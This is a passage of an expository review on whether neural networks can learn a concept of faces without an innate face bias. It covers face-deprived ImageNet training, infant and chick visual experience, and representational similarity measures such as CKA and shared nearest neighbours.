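Xu and colleagues tested what neural networks learn without seeing faces. They used face-detection software and two human raters to remove every ImageNet picture with a human or other primate face in it, including cartoons and artworks. After dropping the categories with too few pictures left, they had 662,619 pictures in 736 categories. They trained AlexNet and a more powerful network, ResNet-18, on this set and compared them with ordinary versions.

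To test each network, the researchers replaced its final layers with new classifiers and trained those on labelled pictures. One classifier sorted pictures into faces and 204 kinds of object. The other identified which of 133 people a photograph showed, a task in which random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

| Accuracy | Trained with faces | Trained without faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
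| AlexNet, recognising a picture as a face | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18, recognising a picture as a face | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| AlexNet, identifying the person | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-18, identifying the person | 59.8% | 65.3% |

The network trained without faces was somewhat worse than an ordinary network at recognising faces as faces, but slightly better at identifying people. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected. An ordinary network represents faces as a tight group, which makes them easy to separate from objects but harder to separate from each other. In the network trained without faces, the representations of faces were more spread out and more like those of objects.

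The result for identifying people is weaker than it looks, though, because the new classifier trained on 33,250 labelled faces before the test, 250 of each person. Its first layer had about 177 million adjustable connections (43,264 × 4,096). Features learned from objects may keep much of the information that distinguishes people, but a network may need many labelled faces to use it. This could also explain why Dobs and colleagues found object-trained networks poor at recognising faces.

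Xu and colleagues also looked for face-selective channels, which are sets of units that apply the same filter at different places in the picture. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they found two in the network trained without faces and four in the ordinary one. The two channels responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, while the four in the ordinary network averaged 3.63 times. The two also responded about equally to upright and inverted faces, whereas the four preferred upright ones. A preference for faces as weak as 1.29 times might not show up in a brain scan, so the result may not conflict with the failure to find normal face patches in face-deprived monkeys.

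Two face-selective channels is about what one would expect for any category. The layer has 256 channels, and Xu and colleagues compared 205 categories. If the channels were spread evenly across the categories, about 1.25 channels would respond most to each one (256 / 205). Xu and colleagues trained five more networks without faces, and each had one or two face-selective channels. The selectivity is real, because these channels also responded more to faces than to objects in a separate set of pictures, but having so few of them gives no reason to think that faces are special to the network.

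Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that a unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to almost everything and slightly more to faces. Xu's channels are of the second kind. They show that a network can learn features from dogs, cars and furniture that make faces fairly easy to separate from other things, but not that the network had a concept of a face before the test, because the experimenters supplied that category by grouping the face photographs under one label.

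The result still supports part of the argument that "face" is a natural abstraction. If general features already make faces stand out, a learner may need to see only a few before it treats them as a group. Researchers could test this by adding unlabelled faces to Xu's training set a few at a time and counting how many it takes for the network to group them. However, when Baek and colleagues trained networks on 500 categories without recognisable faces, a classifier reading the face-selective units detected faces less well than before the training. Learning about other things may therefore make some learners worse at detecting faces.

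### Gaze and expression

Self-supervised learning could make a network worse at reading faces. Orhan and colleagues assume that the important things in a scene change slowly, so they train the network to give the same answer for every frame in a 288-second episode. In that time, a father may smile, frown, and look at his child, a cup and the door. The network gains nothing by distinguishing these moments and may do better by ignoring the differences. Many contrastive methods also flip some of the pictures left to right. This teaches a network to treat glances to the left and right as equivalent, although an infant must tell them apart to follow its father's gaze.

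A network trained to recognise people may still keep traces of gaze and expression, and a classifier might be able to use them. Rosemblaum and colleagues' fully trained network had learned to recognise people from different angles, but its representations still differed more when the angle changed more. Researchers would have to test whether gaze and expression leave similar traces.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* does not establish that a network can learn to read faces without an innate bias, because a network can respond to the emotional content of a picture without interpreting anyone's face. The best evidence that a system can learn to detect gaze without labels still comes from Ullman and colleagues, whose system depended on a ready-made face detector.

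Of the four abilities, grouping faces is the one with the strongest evidence that a network can learn it without an innate face bias, as long as the training pictures include faces. There is also good evidence that a network can learn to detect photographed faces, although it may not respond to the simple patterns that newborns prefer. Networks can also learn to tell people apart, but those that succeeded were trained on far more labelled faces than any infant gets. There is little evidence that a network can learn to read gaze or expression from unlabelled pictures alone, and an infant's early attraction to faces may be hardest to replace for these tasks.

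## Whether the training data already carry the human bias

The networks that learned to group faces without an innate bias trained on photographs people had taken or on video from cameras children wore on their heads. Those people and children had the usual interest in faces, which influenced what the cameras recorded. The networks may therefore have benefited from the human bias through their training data.

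As an objection to the evidence from networks, this has three premises:

1. The training pictures show faces more often, or more clearly, than pictures from a camera pointed without regard to people would.
2. They do so because of the human bias towards faces.
3. Without that help, the networks would not have formed the category "face", or would have formed a different one.

If all three are true, these networks aren't evidence that a learner without the bias would form the category. If only the first two are true, the bias may not have been necessary, even if it made faces easier for the networks to learn.

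### Who points the camera

It is hard to doubt that photographs reflect people's interest in faces. Photographers usually get a person's face in the frame, in focus and the right way up, and whoever assembles a collection then chooses among the results. It is less certain that this interest comes from the innate bias, because adults' interest in faces isn't the same as a newborn's. Adults have spent their lives learning that faces are worth looking at. A network trained on their photographs benefits from that learning, whether or not an innate bias started it.

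For infant video, the second premise depends on how closely an infant's head follows its interest. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Contributions of head-mounted cameras to studying the visual environments of infants*, caution that the camera's view is often close to the infant's gaze but not identical to it. Yoshida and Smith (2008), in *What's in View for Toddlers?*, found that toddlers' eyes and heads moved together closely enough during play with objects for the camera's view to be a fair substitute for gaze. *Infants' use of eye movements to explore their natural environment*, a conference abstract on infants aged 2 to 15 months, reports that the youngest infants' eyes stayed nearest to the middle of their range, so head direction is a better guide to gaze at that age than it is later.

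But an infant whose head points at a face may not have turned it there to see the face. In *Using Head-Mounted Eye Tracking to Examine Infant Face Looking During Naturalistic Freeplay*, infants playing with their caregivers had a face in view 23% of the time and looked at it for 19% of that time, or about 4% of the session. The visibility of faces was unrelated to how much the infants looked at them. If infants had been turning their heads to look at faces, the two should have been correlated. Franchak, Kretch and colleagues (2011), in *Head-Mounted Eye Tracking*, likewise found that six 14-month-olds rarely looked at their mothers' faces after their mothers spoke to them.

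The camera also records far more than the child looks at. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) gives the field of view of the camera that recorded Orhan and Lake's data as 109 by 70 degrees. The 14-degree squares that researchers cut around toddlers' gaze in the toy experiment would cover less than 3% of this camera's frame. A network trained on the whole frame therefore gets little benefit from the child's eye movements.

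This weakens the second premise for older infants at play, but not for the first months, when faces fill much more of the view and head and eyes are more closely aligned. Even then, caregivers do much of the selecting by leaning in. Whether that counts as help from the human bias depends on the question. If the question is what an infant born without the bias would learn, caregivers' behaviour belongs in the training data, because that infant would still have caregivers, though they might lean in less if it never looked back. If the question is whether any learner would find "face" because of how the world is structured, a caregiver who puts their face in front of the camera is giving the learner human help.

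### Views that no infant chose

One way to test the third premise is to replace infants' video with someone else's. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of training data: 863 hours of video from cameras worn on young children's heads, video from cameras worn on adults' heads, instructional videos, and captioned photographs. They trained the same kinds of network on similar amounts of each. On a combined score for recognising and locating objects, a network trained without labels reached about 51 with the children's video, 53 with the adults' and 55 with the instructional videos. A network trained on the photographs reached about 66.

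So photographs that people have selected help by a wide margin, but the infants' choice of views gave no advantage over the adults'. None of these scores is specifically about faces. Adults also turn towards people, so comparing infants' views with adults' doesn't remove the influence of human interests.

In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on views that no person had chosen. They built a virtual white room containing one rotating object, and a simulated agent produced 80,000 images by moving to random places and turning its head in all directions. Unlike convolutional networks, transformers have few built-in assumptions about space, so they have to learn which parts of an image belong together. Before training, the transformers grouped unfamiliar objects by colour. After training, all but the smallest grouped them by shape, as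 did transformers trained on video from cameras worn on adults' heads.

The same experiment shows how a bias in attention could do harm. In one version, the agent still moved around the room but always stared straight at the object. The networks trained on its views became only partially sensitive to shape. Pandey and colleagues think head movements had given the networks a variety of views they needed. Training also failed when the researchers shuffled the images, which removed information about their order. Convolutional networks failed only with shuffled images. An infant that only stared at the middle of a face might therefore learn less about its shape than one that also glanced around, unless its brain had spatial assumptions like those of a convolutional network.

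These results count against the third premise for shape, but they don't settle it for faces. The agent had no preference for the object, but the experimenters had removed almost everything else from the room. In a family's home, a randomly pointed camera would often record only the floor. To test the premise for faces, researchers could put wide-angle cameras in ordinary homes, at places chosen without regard to people, and cut views from the video in random directions. If a network trained on those views still grouped faces together, neither an infant's bias nor a photographer's would be necessary for that ability.

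### Infant video and the meanings of words

Captioned photographs reflect human selection both in their framing and in their captions, where someone has written down what matters in the picture. Lin and colleagues examined how much such captions help a network connect words with what they refer to. They first measured how well the words and pictures in each dataset match by comparing those from the same moment with random pairings. The score runs from 0 (no better than random) to 1.

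They then tested a contrastive network, which learns to match pictures with words, and a generative one, which learns to produce captions. They gave each network about 3,700 two-choice questions on nouns, adjectives and sentence structure, using words from its own training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Contrastive network | Generative network |
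| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

To check that the match between photographs and captions was responsible, Lin and colleagues gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive network's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half of the captions wrong, 61.2% with three quarters wrong, and 48.8% with all of them wrong. Even with three quarters wrong, it was well above what the same design achieved with children's video. Either speech in a home matches what the child sees less than a quarter of the time, as the scores in the table suggest, or the photographs have other advantages, such as a clear subject in the middle.

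Human selection in the data therefore makes a large difference for words, as the objection would predict. But the children's video also reflects whatever selection children and their caregivers make, and it was almost useless to these networks. Children learn words from the same kind of experience, so they must be using something the networks don't. Lin and colleagues suggest several candidates, including better tracking of what people referred to a moment ago, and social cues such as pointing and the direction of a speaker's gaze. An early bias towards faces could help a child to use a speaker's gaze, but the experiment doesn't show that it does, since any of the other candidates might be enough.

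### What a network can learn and how a child learns

Even if a network could learn to group faces from video that human interest hadn't influenced, that wouldn't show that children learn the category the same way.

In *Beyond learnability*, a commentary on Orhan and Lake, Yuan accepts that their networks make it computationally plausible for children to acquire visual categories without strong built-in biases, but sees the differences between the networks and children as clues to how children actually learn. Orhan and Lake's training method relied on altered copies of each frame, such as crops, whereas children get variety by moving and handling things. Yuan suspects that the artificial copies only approximate this variety. Yuan also suggests that young infants' blurred vision and preference for simple patterns may help them notice the overall structure shared by different views of an object.

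Pandey and colleagues' 2025 study found that the altered copies can determine whether a network groups objects by colour or by shape. Transformers trained on adults' video without any alterations grouped objects by colour. They still did so when the frames were blurred, flipped or cropped, but removing or changing the colours led them to group by shape. People's knowledge can therefore get into a network through the training method as well as through the pictures, because someone has to decide which differences the network should ignore. In this case an eye could have the same effect, since all but the smallest network learned to group by shape when the researchers replaced the alterations with a filter that, like the human retina, kept colour only near the centre of view.

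Repetition is another difference. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, networks that learn to connect words with one child's video are usually trained by shuffling the recordings and going through them up to 400 times. The paper cites a 2025 criticism by Bowers that this makes such networks uninformative about how children learn. Repetition mattered in the paper's experiments, where the networks had to choose which of four frames matched a word and guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was about 57% with 400 shuffled passes, but barely above chance with a single pass in the original order. The paper's own method also takes the video in order but replays stored parts of it, so the network is trained on each item about six times. Its accuracy was 43% with the default store, which held more than half of the video, and 38% with a store that held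 about an eighth.

A child has memory and may replay some of its experience during sleep, so one pass without replay is probably too strict a standard, but 400 passes through shuffled recordings is much too generous.

The networks get fewer hours of visual input than a child does. The largest collection from a single child mentioned here, 221 hours, covers ages 6 to 32 months. At ten waking hours a day, that is less than 3% of what the child saw in that period. A network that succeeds with so little might do better with the rest. But the recordings also leave out the child's first six months. By six months, the newborn preference for faces has faded and a learned one has replaced it, so a network that starts with random weights is trained on the experience of a child who already knows what a face is. These recordings therefore can't show what the innate bias contributes to an infant's input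 when it matters most.

### A world model trained on children's video

Better learning methods can close some of the gap between networks and children without changing the data. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. That is roughly as much as one child sees in three months. "Zero-shot" means the network performs a task without any examples of that task.

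During training, the network sees one frame of video and a random 10% of another frame from a fraction of a second later. It has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network needs the few visible patches of the second mainly to work out what has moved. The researchers then extract other abilities by changing the input slightly and seeing how the prediction changes. To find the edges of a cup, for instance, the procedure is:

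1. Take one small patch of the cup and move it, as if the cup had shifted.
2. Have the network predict the rest of the picture.
3. Compare this with its prediction when nothing has moved.
4. Count everything that moved along with the patch as part of the same object.

| Task | Result after training on children's video |
| --- | --- |
| Following points from one frame to another | Competitive with networks trained on labelled data for real videos, slightly worse for synthetic ones |
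| Judging which of two points is further away, using two views | Over 90% correct |
| Finding the outlines of objects | About as good as some networks trained on labelled outlines, slightly worse than the best |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | Close to 100% in almost all of five categories |

The last score comes from a lenient test. The researchers showed the network where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was. Even so, another leading video network failed to reach this level when Aw and colleagues trained it on the same children's video, although it reached it after its usual training on much more data. So any bias in the children's video wasn't enough by itself to produce the ability, and the learning method also mattered.

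A version trained on only 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings once, in order of the child's age, with shuffling only within periods of up to a day. These abilities, unlike word learning, don't seem to require hundreds of repetitions or a variety of households.

Aw and colleagues count three things as innate in their model: the architecture, the learning rule, and the short programs that extract each ability, such as the four steps above. They argue that evolution could have supplied such programs because they are compact, and that the results challenge theories in which infants are born with extensive knowledge of objects. A detector for three dark blobs would also be compact, so the results aren't evidence against an innate one. The results show that a network's failure on children's video is weak evidence for innate knowledge,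 because a better learning method may succeed on the same video. The poor scores for word learning are weak evidence for the same reason.

The model was not designed to learn categories, which the researchers list as a limitation. It could presumably outline a head, since the parts of a head move together, but the experiments don't show whether it would represent two people's faces as similar. When the network predicted how an object would move, some of its internal components consistently tracked the hand that was moving it, even without the special signal for such events that Ullman and colleagues had given their system. But a hand caused the movement in every test scene, so the network may have been tracking whatever moved first.

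### Chicks and networks raised in the same room

Researchers can control what a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a child. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raised 35 chicks from hatching, each alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For the first week, each chick saw this object turn back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed the same object from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, alongside an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time with the object they knew, even when a new angle made it look very different.

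Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what an agent would see as it moved and turned its head. They trained networks on 10,000 of these images, without labels, and tested whether a simple classifier could use the networks' representations to distinguish the two objects from new angles. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6% across five training methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

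Some of that accuracy didn't come from learning. Untrained convolutional networks scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34. Better evidence of learning comes from a network with only four layers, which learned by giving similar representations to images close together in time. Its accuracy rose from 52.5% before training to 77.2% after. Transformers also learned the task. Most of the networks that learned from timing did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks, which suggests that the networks and the chicks were using similar information.

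The classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it trained on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. When the researchers trained it on only one range, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. They also ran a test without labels, in which the network had to reconstruct each picture and a smaller error counted as recognition. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers passed.

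*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, an earlier paper using the same approach, concluded that they are not. The researchers matched the networks' surroundings to the chicks', but not the number of images. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal gets about three million images in its first week, assuming ten a second and allowing for sleep. The networks trained on at most 80,000. By that rough measure, the networks needed far fewer images than the chicks received, but nobody knows how few the chicks needed.

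The networks also had help collecting their images, because the agent's program made it look at the room thoroughly from many places. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Recognition*, the learners had to gather their own. These artificial chicks learned by trial and error, with rewards generated inside the program, such as one for encountering something new. They came to prefer the object they had grown up with, but most recognised it only from familiar angles, while almost all of the real chicks recognised it from new ones. In a companion study, *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, every real chick recognised the object against new backgrounds, but no artificial chick did.

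Real chicks may therefore have an innate advantage in how they explore, how they learn from what they find, or both. Unlike the earlier networks, the artificial chicks chose their own views, but they also used a different learning method and were tested differently, so the experiments can't show which difference caused the failure. The experiments also provide no evidence of a bias towards faces in particular.

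For objects, the chamber experiments are the best available answer to the objection that human attention has already shaped the training data. No photographer, infant or caregiver chose the networks' training images, and the networks still learned to recognise an object from new angles. But the experimenters gave the chicks and the networks only one thing to learn about, so there was very little for an attentional bias to select between.

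The chambers could test faces more directly. Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks raised in similar conditions learned to recognise faces from new angles. Experimenters could raise chicks with a face on one screen and an equally complex object on the other, and record where each chick looked. They could then train one network on the views the chick chose and another on the same number of random views from the same chamber. If the first network learned more about the face, the chick's choice of views would explain the difference. If both eventually learned to recognise the face equally well, the bias would have affected only the speed of learning.

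## How to tell whether two learners have the same concept

Two learners can recognise faces equally well and still have different concepts of a face. Suppose that two classifiers both sort 1,000 photographs into faces and other things without a mistake. One responds to the texture of skin, eyes and lips, and the other responds to three dark blobs on a paler oval. They would disagree about some other pictures:

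| Picture | Texture classifier | Blob classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photograph of a face | Face | Face |
| Face with a surgical mask | Face | Not a face |
| Simple cartoon face | Not a face | Face |
| Photograph of a face, upside down | Face | Not a face |
| Electrical socket with two holes above a third | Not a face | Face |

In ordinary photographs, the texture and the blobs nearly always occur together, so adding more photographs to the test wouldn't distinguish the classifiers. Testing only on photographs can miss differences in real networks too. Most of Janini and Cichy's networks detected photographed faces but not cartoon ones.

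Two networks can even give the same output for every possible picture and still encode the pictures differently. Suppose one network reduces each picture to two numbers, e for the eyes and m for the mouth, and its last layer adds them. Another network stores 10e and m, and its last layer divides the first number by ten before adding. Their outputs are always identical, and their representations contain the same information, which is all that a natural latent guarantees. But two faces that differ only in the eyes are ten times as far apart in the second network's representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified kind of network and concludes that most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't share a representation.

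The difference matters when the networks meet something new. Suppose both see one face labelled "Anna" and then apply the name to whichever pictures are closest to that face. The second network's choices will depend almost entirely on the eyes. Researchers therefore compare the networks' representations as well as their answers.

### Three measures

To compare two networks, researchers show both the same pictures and record how each network represents each picture as a list of numbers. The two networks' lists can have different lengths, because the measures below compare relationships among the pictures.

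Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, correlates two tables of distances:

1. For each network, measure the distance between the lists for every pair of pictures.
2. Put the distances in a table, with one entry for each pair.
3. Correlate the first network's table with the second's, entry by entry.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses similarities instead:

1. Subtract from each number its average over all the pictures.
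2. For pictures i and j, multiply their two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Call the total K_ij in the first network and L_ij in the second. Include each picture paired with itself.
3. Calculate

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums are over all pairs of pictures. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and the largest similarities affect it most because the formula multiplies similarities together.

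The third measure, shared nearest neighbours, ignores how far apart the pictures are:

1. For each picture, find the k closest pictures in each network.
2. Count how many of them are the same in both networks, and divide by k.
3. Average the result over all the pictures.

The three measures can give very different answers. Take photographs of Anna, Ben, a mug and a teapot, with these distances:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
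| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna and Ben | 9 | 1 |
| Mug and teapot | 1 | 9 |
| Each of the four pairs of a face and an object | 10 | 10 |

In both networks, Anna and Ben are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the mug and the teapot, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the correlation between the two networks' six distances is only 0.02. The four face–object pairs are above the average distance (8.33) in both networks, which raises the correlation, but the other two pairs swap distances, which lowers it by almost as much. CKA is 0.80 because both networks have a wide gap between faces and objects, and this gap contributes most to the calculation.

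Whether A and B share a concept depends on which ability we test. Both separate faces from objects, so by that test they share the concept of a face. But A places Anna and Ben far enough apart to distinguish them easily, while B places them almost together. A neighbour score, which measures how often the two networks give a picture the same nearest neighbour, can miss this difference entirely. The score also has to be compared with chance, because with only four pictures, two unrelated networks would match a third of the time.

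### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started the current debate about shared representations with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that neural networks are representing data in increasingly similar ways, even when one network processes pictures and another processes text. Researchers can compare the two kinds by giving one photographs and the other their captions. Huh and colleagues reported that as both kinds get larger, the distances they measure between items become more similar. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

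*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the proposed reasons why different learners might form similar representations. A representation that has to serve many tasks must satisfy many constraints, so fewer representations will work. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. If this is right, a sufficiently capable learner without an innate bias towards faces should form much the same representation of them as other learners do.

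But the similarity scores themselves rise with network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. One is width, the number of entries in each list. When the lists have far more entries than there are pictures, each picture tends to resemble only itself, so any two tables of similarities look alike and CKA goes up. In the data they re-examined, some lists had eight times as many entries as there were pictures. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer network gives 288 chances to find a good match by luck, and comparing deeper networks gives more.

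Their correction works as follows:

1. Calculate the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle one network's items, so that photographs no longer go with their own captions, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times, and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Treat the threshold as the new zero:

calibrated score = (original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

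A score below the threshold becomes 0. If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language network, using 1,024 photographs and captions. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with size. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore seem to match more closely in which items they place near each other, as A and B did, but there is little evidence that their overall layouts match more closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only for the neighbour measure.

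*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that comparing shared neighbours with CKA mixes up two differences, because shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two networks have in common. All 204 pairings agreed more than expected by chance on both measures, and agreement generally rose with size on both.

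The second measure partly overlaps with the first, because a minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour, unless there are ties. This may partly explain why the two scores had a correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the networks agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|ln D_A − ln D_B| / τ)

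D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical long distance in that network. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. In the example with Anna and Ben, both networks have a typical long distance of 10, so the lengths become 0.9 and 0.1. With τ = 1, the weight is 1/9, and the perfect neighbour score falls to 0.11. The real networks lost much less at τ = 1, keeping about 86% of their neighbour score and 83% of their spanning-tree score. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to 0.39. The real networks then kept 39% of their neighbour score and 35% of their spanning-tree score.

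The advantage of larger networks faded at both scales as the test became stricter. This is better evidence than the fall in scores, which a stricter test had to produce. So the networks increasingly share a pattern of which things go together, but the distances between those things remain much less alike.

### Similarity without learning

Agreement above chance doesn't have to come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a study from May, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and then repeated the comparison with untrained versions that had random weights. The untrained models were more alike:

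| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours across 800 problems. Unrelated representations would share fewer than 1% by chance, so shuffling the items would not have accounted for the overlap. The models agreed because they received the same text and processed it with similar architectures. Many untrained vision networks would probably also place two pictures with similar colours close together, though researchers need to check that directly.

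Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. They also found that trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Both figures are well above the 0.612 for all 800 problems, possibly because each group had only about 200 problems and CKA rises with fewer items. The two groups were about the same size, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the overall figure. Even so, if similarity is highest on problems the models get wrong, high similarity can't be a sign that they have found the truth.

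### Networks and people

People's representations don't match each other perfectly either, so any comparison with a network has to allow for that. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They trained a program to encode each person's brain activity separately, then to rotate one person's encodings onto another's without using any photograph that both had seen.

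The researchers tested the result on 515 new photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the program ranked the other person's responses by how closely they matched. The response to the same photograph came first 78% of the time, and its average rank was 2.7, compared with 258 for guessing. But the correlation between two people's distance tables averaged only 0.63. A network that scored 0.6 on a similar test could therefore be nearly as close to a person as another person is. Noise in the brain scans accounts for some of the gap between people, but it didn't explain the gap Dipani and Ratan Murty found between networks and people.

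Most comparisons of brains with language models use a less strict method. Of the 25 brain-scanning studies that López-Cardona and colleagues review, 22 fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a weighted sum of the network's numbers. Such a formula can undo a difference like the one between e and 10e, so a good fit shows that the network contains the right information but not that it arranges the information as a brain does. Larger models generally predicted brain activity better, but this advantage shrank or reversed when Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same dimensions.

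The finding that neighbours converge more than distances may not hold for recordings of the brain. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp, using recordings from six people watching a television series. The networks that best captured standard features of the EEG also matched language models' representations of the scenes more closely, but this relationship was clear only with CKA, not with shared neighbours. Six people and one series provide weak evidence for any general rule, but the result is a reason to report both measures.

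A concept is also more similar to some concepts than to others. People treat a dog and a fish as more alike than a dog and a chair, even though a dog and a fish don't look much alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that vision networks often don't capture these broad similarities. They showed people and networks three pictures at a time and had them pick the odd one out.

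| Type of choice | Networks' agreement with people | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between broadly different categories | 36% to 57% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46% to 63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70% to 94% | 89% |

The networks did best at the boundaries of categories, where many of them had direct training, and worst on broad relationships. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Given a lizard as its only example of an animal, it could easily have classified a plant as an animal too.

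Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained the networks further on simulated human judgements. Agreement with people on the broad choices rose to between 66% and 69%, slightly above the agreement among people, because the researchers scored the networks against the majority answer. The networks also became better at learning categories from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. The networks could therefore represent the human hierarchy, but their original training hadn't led them to it. This is evidence against the idea that learners will find every human concept, particularly the broad ones, without help. It is weaker evidence about "face", because faces look far more alike than animals do.

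### Comparisons of faces

The experiments on the Platonic hypothesis mostly used mixed pictures, captions or reasoning problems. The most careful comparison here for faces is *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), in which Guo, Schütt and colleagues trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks and compared them with the judgements of 864 people. Each person saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

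The six networks predicted people's judgements about equally well when the faces were randomly chosen, computer-generated and seen from the front. Guo and colleagues then used an optimisation program to generate "controversial" pairs, chosen so that the networks would disagree about which pairs were most alike. Two of the networks did clearly worse than the other four on these pairs. Turning the heads and using more realistic faces revealed further differences, and the best network changed with the type of face. An experimenter who had used only the random frontal faces might have concluded that all six networks saw faces in the same way.

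Across all the conditions, three of the six networks agreed best with people, with no significant difference between them. One had learned to identify people in photographs, and another to work out the three-dimensional shape, skin, pose and lighting behind a computer-generated face. The third had only learned to sort ordinary photographs into object categories. None of the six agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

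The object network's success is good evidence that a learner can acquire much of the human sense of which faces look alike without being trained on a task that involves faces. But its training set, ImageNet, contains many faces, and people labeled the images. The experiment also compared faces only with other faces, so it can't show whether the networks and the participants would agree about masks, cartoons or electrical sockets.

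The evidence on shared neighbours suggests that networks trained on large photo collections tend to place faces near other faces in their representations. It doesn't show that different networks would place Anna's face at a similar distance from Ben's. Some of the similarity between networks could also come from the human interests that shaped their training data.

### A fair test for "face"

A fair test would start with learners that differ in the bias and in as little else as possible. For example, researchers could train two copies of a network in the same simulated home, one with a tendency to look towards face-like patterns and one without, and then compare both with people. The test pictures would need to include:

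- photographs of faces from many angles, and the same photographs upside down and in reversed contrast;
- faces with the mouth, the eyes or everything covered;
- cartoons, three-blob patterns and the faces of other animals;
- objects that look like faces, and pale ovals such as plates that don't;
- controversial pictures generated to make the two networks disagree.

The researchers could then check agreement at several levels, from "animal" and "person" down to "Anna", using both a neighbour measure and a distance measure. They would need three baselines: shuffled pictures, untrained copies of the networks, and the agreement between one person and another. The untrained copies matter most for the claim that the learners found the concept themselves, because the shuffled baseline doesn't account for similarity that existed before learning.

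Even if two learners matched on all of these measures, that would not settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same brain activity as a dog, why does that activity represent a dog, rather than "a dog, or a horse in poor light"? Similarly, a unit that responds to both faces and electrical sockets could be a face detector that makes mistakes or an accurate detector of three dark blobs. We cannot tell which it is by correlating its responses with pictures.

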